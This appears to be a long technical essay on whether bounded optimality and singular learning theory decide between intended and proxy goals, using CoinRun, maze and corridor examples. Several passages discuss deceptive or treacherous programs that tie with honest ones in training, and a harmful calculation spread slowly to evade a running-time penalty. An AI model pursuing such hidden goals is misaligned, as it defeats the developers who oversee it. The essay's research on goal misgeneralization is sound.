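In an ordinary statistical model, where each of the d parameters affects the predictions in its own way, λ equals d/2. The formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024). In a neural network λ can be much lower, because a parameter that makes no difference near a solution adds nothing to λ. In this sense, a solution is simple if it leaves many parameters free, which is close to Hubinger's idea of counting the parameter settings that produce a function.

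### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose one solution's average training loss is 0.001 lower than another's, but its λ is 5 higher. The first solution fits the training data better, and the second is simpler.

| Training examples | Advantage from better fit (0.001 × n) | Advantage from simplicity (5 × log n) | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 35 | Simpler |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46 | Simpler |
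| 100,000 | 100 | 58 | Better-fitting |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 69 | Better-fitting |

The odds switch from favouring the simpler solution to favouring the better-fitting one at about 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 10,000 examples, they favour the simpler solution by about 4 × 10^15 to 1, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. At 100,000, they favour the better-fitting one even more strongly. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes such jumps as phase transitions.

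A Bayesian learner can favour the simpler solution even when that solution predicts new examples less well. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard result that complexity adds about λ/n to the learner's expected error on new examples. The more complex solution's extra error from this term is therefore 5/n, which falls below its advantage of 0.001 after 5,000 examples. The learner still favours the simpler solution until it has seen about 54,500 examples, because free energy adds up the prediction errors from the first example onwards, including the early ones, when the complex solution did much worse. Between these two sample sizes, bias outweighs a real difference in performance on the training distribution.

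As the number of examples grows, any fixed difference in loss eventually outweighs any fixed difference in λ, so bias only breaks ties for a Bayesian learner with unlimited data. With limited data, a difference in complexity can outweigh a small enough difference in performance.

### Exact ties in the formula

If the two solutions have the same loss, the fit term drops out and λ alone determines which is favoured at every n. The simpler solution's advantage grows from 46 at 10,000 examples to 58 at 100,000. This improves its odds by a factor of 100,000, even though the new examples fit both solutions equally well.

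This result differs from the Bayesian calculation for "go right" and "go to the coin", which compared two single programs and in which further levels of the same kind left the odds unchanged. The formula compares two regions, each containing many slightly different settings. More data eliminate the settings that are slightly wrong, and the region around the simpler solution loses a smaller share of its volume, so the odds shift toward it.

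λ can't separate solutions that have the same λ. In the model with two features that always agree, λ is 1/2 for every pair of weights that fits the data, so a Bayesian learner would have to rely on its prior to choose between them.

The formula also needs a correction when tied solutions make different predictions on the training distribution. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that a term of order √n then appears, because one solution may fit the sample better by chance. If two solutions' losses on a single example typically differ by about 1, their total losses over 10,000 examples will differ by about 100 by chance, which is more than the advantage of 46 from simplicity.

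The correction would matter for the mail-sorting programs r2 and r1r2, which tie only on average, so their scores can differ by chance. But two CoinRun agents that behave identically in training get the same training score, so λ can determine which one is chosen.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theorem behind the formula assumes that the learner applies Bayes' rule to many independent examples from a fixed distribution. Networks trained by gradient descent don't apply Bayes' rule. *Math for AI safety* calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

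There is some evidence that a bias towards simplicity competes with performance in reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended singular learning theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far a policy's reward falls short of the best possible. They proved that a version of λ, the theory's measure of complexity, governs which policies a Bayesian-style learner concentrates on. From this they predicted that ordinary training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

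They observed this pattern in agents trained in a grid world. The agents' regret fell in sudden steps, and their estimated complexity rose at the same points. If other systems develop in the same way, developers who stop training before the last step will get a simpler but worse policy than further training would have produced. However, the theorem concerns the amount of data, whereas the experiment tracked the agents during training, and success in one small environment doesn't establish that the two always correspond.

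Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze results fit the formula in one respect. If distinguishing levels are half as common, the proxy's disadvantage per level is roughly halved, so a learner needs about twice as much data to reject it. For a given amount of training, there should therefore be a threshold frequency of distinguishing levels below which the learner adopts the proxy, and they found one. But the formula implies that ten times as much training should lower the threshold almost tenfold. Their longer training helped only slightly, perhaps because agents that had already learned the proxy no longer collected the experience that would have corrected them.

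Another difference is that a Bayesian learner ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the examples arrive in, whereas the order of goals affected Brown and Young's agents. Describing a bias as a prior plus a complexity penalty therefore leaves out some of what gradient descent does.

The view that bias only breaks ties therefore gives it too small a role. Bias decides exact ties, though luck may settle some of them, and it also shapes behaviour when performance differs only slightly or training stops early. What counts as a slight difference depends on the learner, the task and the amount of training. For example, a few per cent of distinguishing levels were enough to teach the intended goal in CoinRun and the dish game, but not in the other two mazes.

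## Whether bounded optimality is silent on goal misgeneralization

In the mazes and in CoinRun, agents learned the intended goal once enough training levels distinguished it from the proxy. In the original CoinRun training, no level did. Bounded optimality then seems to have nothing to offer a designer who wants the agent to fetch a moved coin. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Bounded optimality ranks programs only by their expected performance over the environment class.
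2. The environment class contains no distinguishing environments.
3. On the given machine, a program that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the proxy goal both reach the highest possible value.

Bounded optimality therefore ranks neither program above the other. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### What the premises require

By definition, only expected performance counts in bounded optimality. Performance here means V, the utility of the history that a program produces on its machine, so it includes the effects of every delay as well as the quality of the decisions. Performance does not include what the program would do in environments with zero probability, however much is at stake there.

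The claim that the class contains no distinguishing environments is an added premise, not part of the theory. Russell and Subramanian define p as the designer's distribution over environments and don't tie it to the training data. The premise holds for CoinRun only if we take the training levels as the class. If one level in a million had a moved coin, and looking for the coin didn't reduce performance on the other levels, the program that fetches it would be strictly better, though the difference would be far too small to detect in training.

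The claim that both programs reach the highest value depends on the machine, which may run one of them too slowly or not at all. It is harder to deny the weaker claim that a bounded-optimal program which fetches the coin has the same value as any program that fits on the machine and behaves differently only when the coin moves. However, some of those programs might stand still or run in circles when the coin moves, and a program that competently pursues a proxy may need more or fewer computing resources than the intended one.

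### A corridor in which the proxy scores higher

The machine's limits can break the tie. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. It earns 1 for reaching the coin and nothing for reaching the other end. "Go right" needs one rule, while "go to the coin" needs a second rule to work out where the coin is, and the delay reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 in every episode.

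Let x be the share of episodes with the coin on the left. "Go right" is worth 1 − x. "Go to the coin" is worth 0.99 whatever x is, and would be worth 1 if looking for the coin took no time.

| Coin on the left | Go right | Go to the coin | Better program | Better program if looking were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.99 | Go right | Tie |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 | Go right | Go to the coin |
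| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | Tie | Go to the coin |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.99 | Go to the coin | Go to the coin |

Bounded optimality favours the proxy, "go right", when the coin is always on the right. It still does when 0.5% of the coins are on the left, even though "go right" misses all of those. If half the coins later turn up on the left, "go right" is worth 0.5 and "go to the coin" is worth 0.99. A designer who chose "go right" for the original corridor would have gained 0.01 per episode there over "go to the coin", but would now lose 0.49 per episode.

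Russell and Subramanian prove a general rule for tasks like this one, where each second of delay lowers the utility by a fixed amount c. (They give the example of keeping a taxi waiting.) The best program is the single decision rule with the highest value of

quality − c × running time.

In the corridor, looking for the coin raises the quality from 1 − x to 1 but carries a time penalty of 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if x is above 1%. A machine twice as fast would cut the penalty to 0.005, and the two programs would tie at x = 0.5%. With the same x and a machine ten times as fast as the original, "go to the coin" would score 0.999 and the other program 0.995. But if the coin is always on the right, a faster machine narrows the gap without ever putting "go to the coin" ahead.

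With a fixed deadline, unlike with a penalty per second, time left over has no value. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program is then the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If both corridor programs finish in time and the coin is always on the right, they tie, and the argument that bounded optimality is silent holds. If only "go right" finishes in time, it is the better program even when 60% of the coins are on the left, because it scores 0.4 on average and the other scores nothing.

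The example also assumes that these are the only two programs. Suppose the machine has room for a third, which goes right and turns back only if it finds no coin there. When the coin is always on the right, this program never turns back, so it scores 1 and ties with "go right". If turning back lowers the score by 0.1, the program scores 1 − 0.1x on average, which beats both of the others when x is between 0% and 10%. The penalty for looking for the coin breaks one tie, but a program that reaches the coin in another way can create a new one. To know whether the premise about equal values holds, we would have to consider every program that fits on the machine.

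### Biases that work through reward

An agent could also learn to go right because its training favours short programs, even if looking for the coin took no extra time or computation. To distinguish these two kinds of influence, Carlsmith calls properties such as speed and simplicity "contributors to reward" if they matter only because they help a system earn reward, and "extra criteria" if training favours them in addition to reward.

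The same argument about simplicity can take either form. A simpler goal may use fewer parameters, leaving more for earning reward. Or two systems may earn the same reward, and training may produce the simpler one because it selects for simplicity as well as reward. Carlsmith mentions a possible case of such an extra criterion. Some networks reach zero training error but still make many errors on new examples, then make fewer if training continues. One explanation is that longer training gives the inductive bias more time to take effect.

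Anything that contributes to reward on the environment class, such as the 0.01 delay penalty, already counts in V, so bounded optimality takes it into account. An extra criterion doesn't change V, so the argument that bounded optimality is silent applies only to extra criteria. Developers can't tell from a single trained agent that goes right which kind of influence produced the behaviour. They could remove the delay penalty and retrain many agents. If the agents still nearly always went right, the penalty could not be the explanation.

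The machine's limits can also favour the intended goal. If the extra reasoning that deception requires lowers a system's reward at all, and the machine can run an otherwise identical honest program, the deceptive program is not bounded-optimal. Carlsmith also considers whether a system that cares directly about a task might do it better than one that does it as a means to something else. He compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because they love the work and the other to earn money for making paperclips. He finds this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

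Neither argument counts against "go right", which requires no deception and less computation than the intended goal. Both arguments also concern small differences. The definition of bounded optimality rules out a program that is even slightly worse than the best one, but a real training process is less exact, so such differences may never affect which program it produces.

Reward can also break a tie in a way that comparing the finished programs would not reveal. Carlsmith reports a suggestion by Paul Christiano that a program's use of parameters and computation may matter more early in training, when a system has few useful structures and little capacity to spare. In the corridor, an untrained agent might need a long time to find the coin, so training might settle on going right. By the time looking for the coin would take almost no extra parameters or computation, the agent might gain nothing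 by learning to do it. Bounded optimality compares finished programs, so it would show a near-tie between the two even though reward had once clearly favoured one of them.

Evan Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the two ways of thinking about bias are equivalent if one sets the constants correctly. We can ask which system earns the most reward for a given level of bias, or which one the bias favours most for a given training loss. The free-energy formula, which adds a penalty for poor fit to a penalty for complexity, is similar. Carlsmith isn't convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. He imagines a house-buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has other preferences that nobody understands well. Carlsmith would look at the prices to predict which house this person will buy.

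Bounded optimality favours one program over another only when their scores differ. If two programs tie, the training process's inductive bias, or chance, must determine which one is learned.

A similar limit applies to Carlsmith's point that training can overcome very long odds. He supposes that there are 2^100 deceptive goals for every honest one, and that each step of gradient descent at least halves the possibilities. A hundred steps could then be enough, and he understands that training a very large model may involve more than a million. But selection for reward can't separate programs that earn the same reward throughout training, however many steps there are.

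### Whether the designer chose the wrong class

A defender of bounded optimality can accept all this and reply that the designer should have put moved coins in the environment class.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth defends a general version of this reply in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). *Outer alignment* usually means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and *inner alignment* that the trained system's goals match that objective. Wentworth argues that if the search for a good policy succeeds, any failure caused by a change of environment is a failure of outer alignment.

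He considers two cases in which a trained policy does something harmful in deployment. If the policy is optimal for the training objective in the training environment, the designers set up a problem to which a harmful policy was a correct answer. If it isn't optimal, a better policy existed and the search failed to find it.

Wentworth illustrates the two cases with human evolution. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so wanting birth control did not reduce their reproduction, and even perfect selection could have left that desire in place. He calls this a failure of outer alignment. He classes masturbation as a true failure of inner alignment, because it was always possible and presumably wasted some effort, so perfect selection would probably have removed it.

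By this test, CoinRun agents that go right are like the people who want birth control, because no program could have earned more reward on the training levels. The mice that kept going to the corner when a few per cent of training levels had the cheese elsewhere belong in the other category, because training failed to find a better program that existed.

In a reply to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, Wentworth adds that an objective isn't well defined without a distribution of data. For example, swapping the labels "true" and "false" in a classifier's objective has the same effect as swapping them in its dataset. Bounded optimality partly supports this claim, since the best program depends on the environment probabilities as much as on the utility function. But Russell and Subramanian define utility over histories, including those that can't occur in the environment class. CoinRun's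 reward function would have given 10 points for a coin in the middle of the level. The designers had therefore specified the right goal for those levels, but this had no effect on training because it included no such levels.

Wentworth's standard for outer alignment is also very demanding, because he requires every system that performs well in training to perform well in deployment. In bounded optimality terms, none of the programs tied for optimal may fail after the shift. If deployment brings perceptions that never arose in the original class of environments, and the machine has spare capacity, at least one of the tied programs will usually respond to them badly.

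One commenter objected that training can never match deployment exactly, so in practice every problem would count as a failure of outer alignment. Wentworth replied that the training environment doesn't have to match as long as the architecture is robust to the kinds of shift that matter, and gave methods that learn causal structure as an example. The reply is reasonable, but it makes part of the solution depend on which programs the machine can run and which of them the learner prefers, so choosing a better class or utility function would not be enough.

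After the discussion, Wentworth added an update in which he treats generalization as a separate requirement. He wrote that a system is aligned if it has outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization. Hubinger had always defined outer alignment using the expected reward over everything the system might encounter, not only its training data, and he therefore classes deception as an inner failure. Much of the disagreement is about which environments the expected reward should cover.

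Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) explains why he considers inner alignment a problem in its own right. A rich space of programs contains some that pursue harmful goals. A powerful search keeps only programs that score very well, and some of the harmful ones do, so the search might return one of them. Demski sees the core problem as the lack of any argument that rules this out, because we know hardly anything about how a training objective relates to the goals of the system it produces.

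Bounded optimality doesn't provide that argument. Taking the argmax amounts to the most powerful search possible, and it doesn't rule out a harmful program that ties for first place.

Demski gives several reasons to doubt that harmful programs are long enough for a preference for short programs to exclude them. A program that predicts a world full of people already has to describe how agents plan, so it may need few extra bits to become an agent with its own goal. A short piece of added code might also turn any harmless program into a treacherous one. And even if we trust our prior, it only gives us confidence that the right program is among the shortest that fit the data, not that it is the very shortest.

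A penalty on running time has a similar weakness. In a standard version, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program, and designers can make the penalty harsher. But a program that runs a traffic-control system for years could spread a slow, harmful calculation over those years. Demski concludes that we don't yet have strong reason to think that such a penalty helps.

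Demski also disagrees with Wentworth about what kind of search is involved in training. Wentworth's definition suits a search that has all the information it needs to score each candidate. In Demski's view, training often lacks that information, and the learner's inductive bias makes up for what is missing. Training can then select harmful programs, whether we call the result an inner failure, an outer failure or both.

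### When nobody knows the deployment conditions

If designers know how deployment will differ from training, the two positions lead to much the same advice. The designers should include the new conditions in the class and check that training finds a good program for them.

If designers are merely unsure what deployment will look like, they can express that uncertainty in the probabilities they give the environments in the class. Suppose the designer of the corridor thinks there is a 10% chance that half the coins will be on the left in deployment, and otherwise expects none there. The expected share on the left is 5%, so "go right" is worth 0.95 and "go to the coin" is worth 0.99. If the designer puts the chance at only 1%, the expected share is 0.5%, and "go right" is better, at 0.995 against 0.99. The two programs are equally good at a 2% chance, and few designers could say confidently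 whether the chance is above or below that.

The harder case is a change that nobody thought of, which has no probability in the designer's class of environments. Saying after the failure that the designer chose the wrong class is true but not much help. Wentworth's position then implies that designers should look for architectures and priors that generalize well. Demski's position implies that they need an argument about which goals a search can produce, one that doesn't depend on a list of future environments. A guarantee of low average error would not be enough for him, because a harmful program could make its few errors at the worst possible moments.

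The two research programmes are compatible, and both go beyond the choice of an environment class. Wentworth is right that distribution shift can cause failures even in a system that pursues no goal of its own, such as a virus that spreads well on one island and badly on the mainland. But Demski's description of what is missing is more useful for unforeseen conditions, because it doesn't depend on the designer having chosen the right class.

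The post *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* defines outer alignment in a way that resembles bounded optimality. Outer alignment holds if outcomes would be good were a particular AI to maximize its reward to the best of its actual abilities, so whether it holds depends on the machine. The post separately requires a process that makes the AI robustly try to maximize that reward, and bounded optimality has no counterpart to this requirement.

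The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that designers should aim for such a match. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes his essay, which criticizes the strategy of capturing what people want in a training objective and then getting an AI to care only about that objective. He thinks each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. His criticism counts against assuming that a good coin-fetching program must contain a copy of the designer's goal. It doesn't count against the definition of bounded optimality, which doesn't require the AI to care about the utility function.

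### Ranking programs and predicting training

Another defence is that bounded optimality is a standard for evaluating programs, so it doesn't have to predict which program training will find. A marking scheme for an exam likewise ranks the possible answers without predicting which ones the students will give.

For the original CoinRun levels, if looking for the coin takes no extra computation, bounded optimality doesn't determine whether "go to the coin" or "go right" is the better program, or which one a learner will acquire. When 2% of the coins in the corridor are on the left, it ranks "go to the coin" higher, but a learner might still go right, as some of the mice did when few levels distinguished the goals. The CoinRun experiments let us predict with some confidence that another agent trained in the same way will go right, but that prediction doesn't establish which program is better.

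The definition of bounded optimality doesn't mention a learner, so its inability to predict what training will produce isn't a strong objection to it. Such predictions are a task for research on learning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* agenda, for instance, aims to understand how training dynamics and inductive biases shape generalization.

A more serious problem is that bounded optimality doesn't determine which program is better. Russell and Subramanian claim that bounded optimality is desirable in reality, and they expect little controversy. They also write that a property worth building into systems should be one that people actually care about. Suppose an engineer writes both CoinRun programs by hand, so that no learner is involved, and the programs score equally well on the original levels. If she cares what happens when the coin is moved, she needs another reason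 to choose between them. She can find one by reading the code, but the developers of a large neural network usually can't.

A defender could answer that bounded optimality is defined relative to a class of environments and implies nothing about behaviour outside it. This answer is consistent, but it weakens the claim that bounded optimality is desirable. The standard then shows only that a program is desirable within that class, so a designer who expects to use the program in other environments needs to know more about it.

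Russell and Subramanian also make the more ambitious claim that artificial intelligence can usefully be characterized as the study of bounded optimality, though they admit that it "may, or may not, stand the test of time". If the field studied only which programs are bounded-optimal, it would leave out the experiments in which copies of a network with nearly equal scores acted differently on unfamiliar data.

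Both kinds of silence affect developers who use bounded optimality as a specification. If they ask only for a bounded-optimal program, they have to accept whichever of the tied programs the search returns. Ranking those programs by their behaviour after a distribution shift would help only if developers could apply the ranking during training or when choosing among the finished programs.

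## Ways to extend bounded optimality beyond the training distribution

Bounded optimality can rank "go to the coin" above "go right" on the original CoinRun levels only if someone changes its definition. A new definition could count more environments, combine the scores differently or allow for uncertainty about the goal. Each change requires some view about unfamiliar situations, and the proposals differ in where they include it and how detailed it has to be. Developers can also leave the definition alone and change the learner's bias directly, for example by editing a language model's pretraining data.

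### One program for every deadline

Russell and Subramanian wanted programs that would keep working when the time pressure changed. They began by loosening their own standard. A program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**) for every program l′ in L_M,

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. The program may need a faster machine, but on that machine it does at least as well as any program does on the old one. A second version compares the programs' worst scores among environments of equal complexity, so it needs a list of environments but no probabilities for them.

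They then considered a family of value functions that all rank the possible actions the same way and differ only in how time affects the score. One member might set a deadline of 3 seconds, another might set a deadline of 15 seconds, and a third might deduct points for every second. A program has *universal asymptotic bounded optimality* if it is asymptotically bounded-optimal for every member of the family.

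To build the universal program, we take the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and run them in that order until the deadline signal arrives. In the mail sorter example, none of the three rules finishes within 1 second, r1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs r1 twice and then r3.

Doubling the deadlines keeps the wasted time within a fixed multiple of the real deadline. Suppose the real deadline is t. The first deadline on the list that is at least t is shorter than 2t. The programs up to and including the one with that deadline take less than twice that deadline in total, so they finish within 4t. On a machine four times as fast, they finish before t.

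On the faster machine, the universal sorter has r1's answer after 0.5 seconds and r3's after 2.75 seconds. If every deadline falls at 3, 6 or 15 seconds, it sorts 70% of the letters correctly, which no program on the original machine can beat. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to 10 seconds, it scores 0.5525, while the best program on the original machine scores 0.25. Most of that gain comes from the hardware. On the original machine, r3 would not finish until 11 seconds, and the universal program would score 0.16.

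A fairer comparison is with the best program designed for both the faster machine and these deadlines, which scores 0.5775. Not knowing the deadlines therefore reduces the score by about 4%. In Russell and Subramanian's own simulation, a universal sorter on a machine four times as fast was quicker and more accurate than the best sequence on the original machine, however often letters arrived.

Without a deadline signal, the universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If each second of computing lowers utility, the best time to stop depends on the size of that loss, so the designer must supply a target quality for each member of the family. The program stops once it reaches the target.

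This extension removes the need for a probability distribution over deadlines but covers no other kind of shift. The environment class and the ranking of the actions stay the same. Each component only has to do well on the original class, so a universal sorter could read stickers instead of postcodes at every deadline.

The looser standard can even admit more proxies. Suppose the penalty for computing time is 0.002 per episode for going right in the corridor and 0.012 for looking for the coin. If the coin is always on the right, "go to the coin" is not bounded-optimal, but a machine six times as fast reduces its penalty to 0.002. Both programs are then asymptotically bounded-optimal, so the looser standard accepts either one, whereas bounded optimality selects the proxy, going right.

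### A small weight on unfamiliar environments

Game theorists met a similar problem with strategies that include foolish responses to moves nobody is expected to make. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed the *trembling-hand* equilibrium. We assume each player has a small chance of making every possible mistake, and ask which strategies remain reasonable as that chance shrinks towards zero. Every situation then has some probability of arising, so a foolish response to it lowers the player's expected utility.

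We can do the same with environments. Let p be the original distribution and q a distribution that gives positive probability to every environment in some wider class. The mixture is

p_η = (1 − η)p + ηq,

where η is a small number. We find the programs with the highest expected performance under p_η and see which remain the best as η shrinks.

Because the machine can run only finitely many programs, the optimal programs stop changing once η is small enough. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every program that isn't optimal under p falls short by at least Δ. When the added environments have weight η, such a program still loses at least (1 − η)Δ on the original environments and can gain at most η on the added ones. If η is below Δ/(1 + Δ), the optimal programs are therefore the ones that score highest under q among those already optimal under p. For the mail sorter, the best score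 is 0.25 and the next best is 0.21, so Δ is 0.04 and any η below about 3.8% is small enough.

The shrinking mixture therefore ranks programs lexicographically, first by their performance under p and then, to break ties, by their performance under q. A description-length bias would break the same ties by program length, so q serves the same function as a prior.

Which program is best can depend on q. If q gives steady deadlines of 3, 6 and 15 seconds almost a third of its weight each, r2r3 wins with an average of about 0.40. If it gives them about 60%, 10% and 30%, r1r2r3 wins with about 0.35. But r2 and r1r2 lose under every q that includes 15-second deadlines, because adding r3 at the end helps with those and never does any harm. A designer can therefore reject these two programs without choosing exact weights.

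The same reasoning works for CoinRun under favourable conditions. Suppose looking for the coin takes no extra time or computation, one program reaches the coin wherever it is reachable, and the reward in the added levels is still for the coin alone. That program does at least as well as "go right" in every level and better in some, so it scores higher under any q that includes levels where it does better. The designer needs to think of moved coins, but doesn't need to estimate how common they will be.

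A fixed penalty per episode changes the result. In the corridor, suppose looking for the coin lowers the score by 0.01 per episode. If half the coins in the added environments are on the left, "go to the coin" scores higher than "go right" only when η is above 2%. As η shrinks, "go right" scores higher again, however badly it does in the added environments. The designer could keep η at 5%, but then η is an ordinary estimate of how likely the shift is.

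Even where a tiny η changes the ranking, it may not change what training produces, because a learner can keep pursuing a proxy when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. The rule is more useful as a separate test, in which developers first find programs that do well under p and then compare them on environments drawn from q. This test helps only if at least one of those programs pursues the intended goal.

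### Averaging over every computable environment

A designer who doesn't trust any particular list of unfamiliar environments might try to include all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines such a measure. It scores an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. A bounded version would choose the program in L_M with the highest Υ, although nobody could calculate the scores exactly, because no algorithm computes K.

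Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. They illustrate this with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still consider the player who says yes more intelligent, and think the measure should reward agents that act on simple patterns, even though this sometimes fails.

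The measure does not contain the designer's goal, because each environment supplies its own rewards. Some computable environments look like CoinRun and reward getting the coin, while others look the same but reward reaching the right-hand end. Both kinds give the same rewards as long as the coin is at the right-hand end. If the shortest description of the second kind is 10 bits shorter, the simplicity prior gives it 1,024 times the weight, which favours the proxy over the designer's goal. When the coin first moves, an agent with a high Υ should therefore go right and see whether it is rewarded.

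*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that a policy has the highest possible intelligence exactly when it is optimal for a Bayesian with the corresponding prior. For an agent without limits on computation, the optimal policy is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth than AIXI would, and that people should not want AIXI to drive their cars.

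One way to avoid the weights is to reject a program only if another program does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A program that is not rejected is *Pareto optimal*. This test rejected r2 when the added environments were a few mail-sorting deadlines. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments contains all computable ones.

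Their proof shows that no rival can match a given policy π in every environment and beat it in at least one. To beat π anywhere, the rival must choose a different action after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give the maximum reward forever if the agent takes π's action and no reward forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment. The same construction gives an environment that rewards an agent for running past the coin, and another that rewards it for standing still.

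The outcome therefore depends entirely on the weights, which depend on the language in which we measure K. Leike and Hutter show how much this can matter with a *dogmatic prior*. They take any computable policy and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. An optimal Bayesian agent with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. Following the policy gives it no evidence against this environment, since an ordinary one would have looked the same.

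An agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible Υ if the language used to define Υ is chosen suitably. AIXI can score close to zero, while the best agent scores close to 1, when Υ is defined with a different language from the one AIXI uses.

This can happen even if the two languages have short interpreters for each other. When ε is 0.001, programs in the ordinary language need only 10 extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. An interpreter for the dogmatic language, written in the ordinary one, has to describe the favoured policy and ε, but a policy such as "do nothing" or "always go right" has a short description.

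Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent with a finite lifetime. The prior still gives every computable environment positive weight, but the agent's actions do not affect its expected reward, as if its controls had been scrambled at random. All policies then tie, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Averaging over every computable environment therefore does not guarantee fewer ties.

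They regard both priors as unnatural, and a designer could reasonably reject them. But it is hard to say in general which languages are natural. One attempt was to rank languages by how briefly each can simulate the others, but no stable ranking of this kind exists. A designer who uses Υ chooses a language instead of a list of environments, and the choice of language is harder to inspect.

### Low regret under many shifts

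Another way to do without weights is to judge a program by the environment in which its regret, or shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. We then choose the program in L_M whose largest regret over a wider class **E**⁺ is smallest:

l = argmin max [V*(M, E) − V(l, M, E)],

where the minimum is over programs, the maximum is over environments in **E**⁺, and V*(M, E) is the best score any program on the machine could get in E.

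In the corridor, this rule succeeds where the shrinking mixture failed. "Go to the coin" has a regret of 0.01 wherever the coin is. "Go right" has no regret when the coin is on the right and a regret of 1 when it is on the left. The rule therefore selects "go to the coin" without an estimate of how often the coin will be on the left. A designer who is almost certain that the coin will stay on the right might think a regret of 0.01 per episode is too high.

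Ties can still occur. If the class contains every deadline, r2 and r2r3 both have a maximum regret of 0.2, the smallest of any sequence of the three rules. Both lose that much when the deadline is 3 seconds, by which time r1 would have had an answer. Choosing r2r3 over r2 requires a second criterion that rejects a program if another does at least as well at every deadline and better at some deadline.

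The class of environments must also be limited. If it contained every computable environment, then for each program it would include one that gives no reward forever after that program's first action and the maximum reward after any other first action. Every program would then have the largest possible regret, so all would tie. Under this rule, the designer doesn't have to assign prior weights to environments but must still decide which ones are possible.

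Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved what an agent must know to have low regret under many shifts. Their theorem concerns tasks with a single decision, described by a graph of which variables cause which. A shift is a *local intervention*, which changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables. It might fix the value, reverse it or move an object to the left. The theorem assumes that:

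- the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility;
- the best policy depends on the distribution of those variables;
- the utility function is known and does not change;
- the agent does well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and under every random mixture of them.

For almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all these shifts determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent's regret is at most a small δ, its policies determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. The result allows the agent to know which shift has occurred. It also covers agents that don't know, because doing well without that knowledge is harder.

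An invented example shows how behaviour can reveal a causal model. An agent decides whether to take an umbrella, without looking outside, and scores 1 if the choice suits the weather. It rains on 80% of days, so the agent should take the umbrella. If something prevents rain on a randomly chosen share λ of days, it rains on only 0.8(1 − λ) of days. An optimal agent that knows λ stops taking the umbrella when λ passes 37.5%, because the chance of rain then falls below 50%. An observer who sees the agent switch there can calculate that the normal chance of rain is 0.5/0.625, or 80%.

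If lowering the air pressure moves the switching point to 44.4%, the chance of rain at low pressure must be 90%, and pressure must influence rain. If pushing a barometer's needle to "low" does not move the switching point, the needle does not influence rain. Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same method, finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. It fails only for finely balanced tasks, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

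Requiring low regret rules out "go right" if the shifts include moved coins, because the intended utility function defines the regret. Having a causal model doesn't rule it out, because Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that understood perfectly how coins, walls and enemies interact could use that knowledge to reach either the coin or the wall. Finding a good causal model inside a trained system is therefore evidence of competence, but not of which goal the system pursues.

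CoinRun also falls outside the theorem, which assumes that an agent's actions do not change its environment, because a player's moves change the level. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like this, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Some shifts, such as the appearance of a new variable, do not fit their framework naturally.

The theorem implies that if a training method guarantees low regret under all these shifts, its data and assumptions together must be enough to identify the causal model. Observing how often two variables occur together does not generally show which causes the other, so developers must either carry out interventions or make assumptions about causes, which are again an inductive bias. A program with no regret must also contain as much information as the causal model. If the machine has too little memory to run such a program, the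 designer has to decide which shifts matter most.

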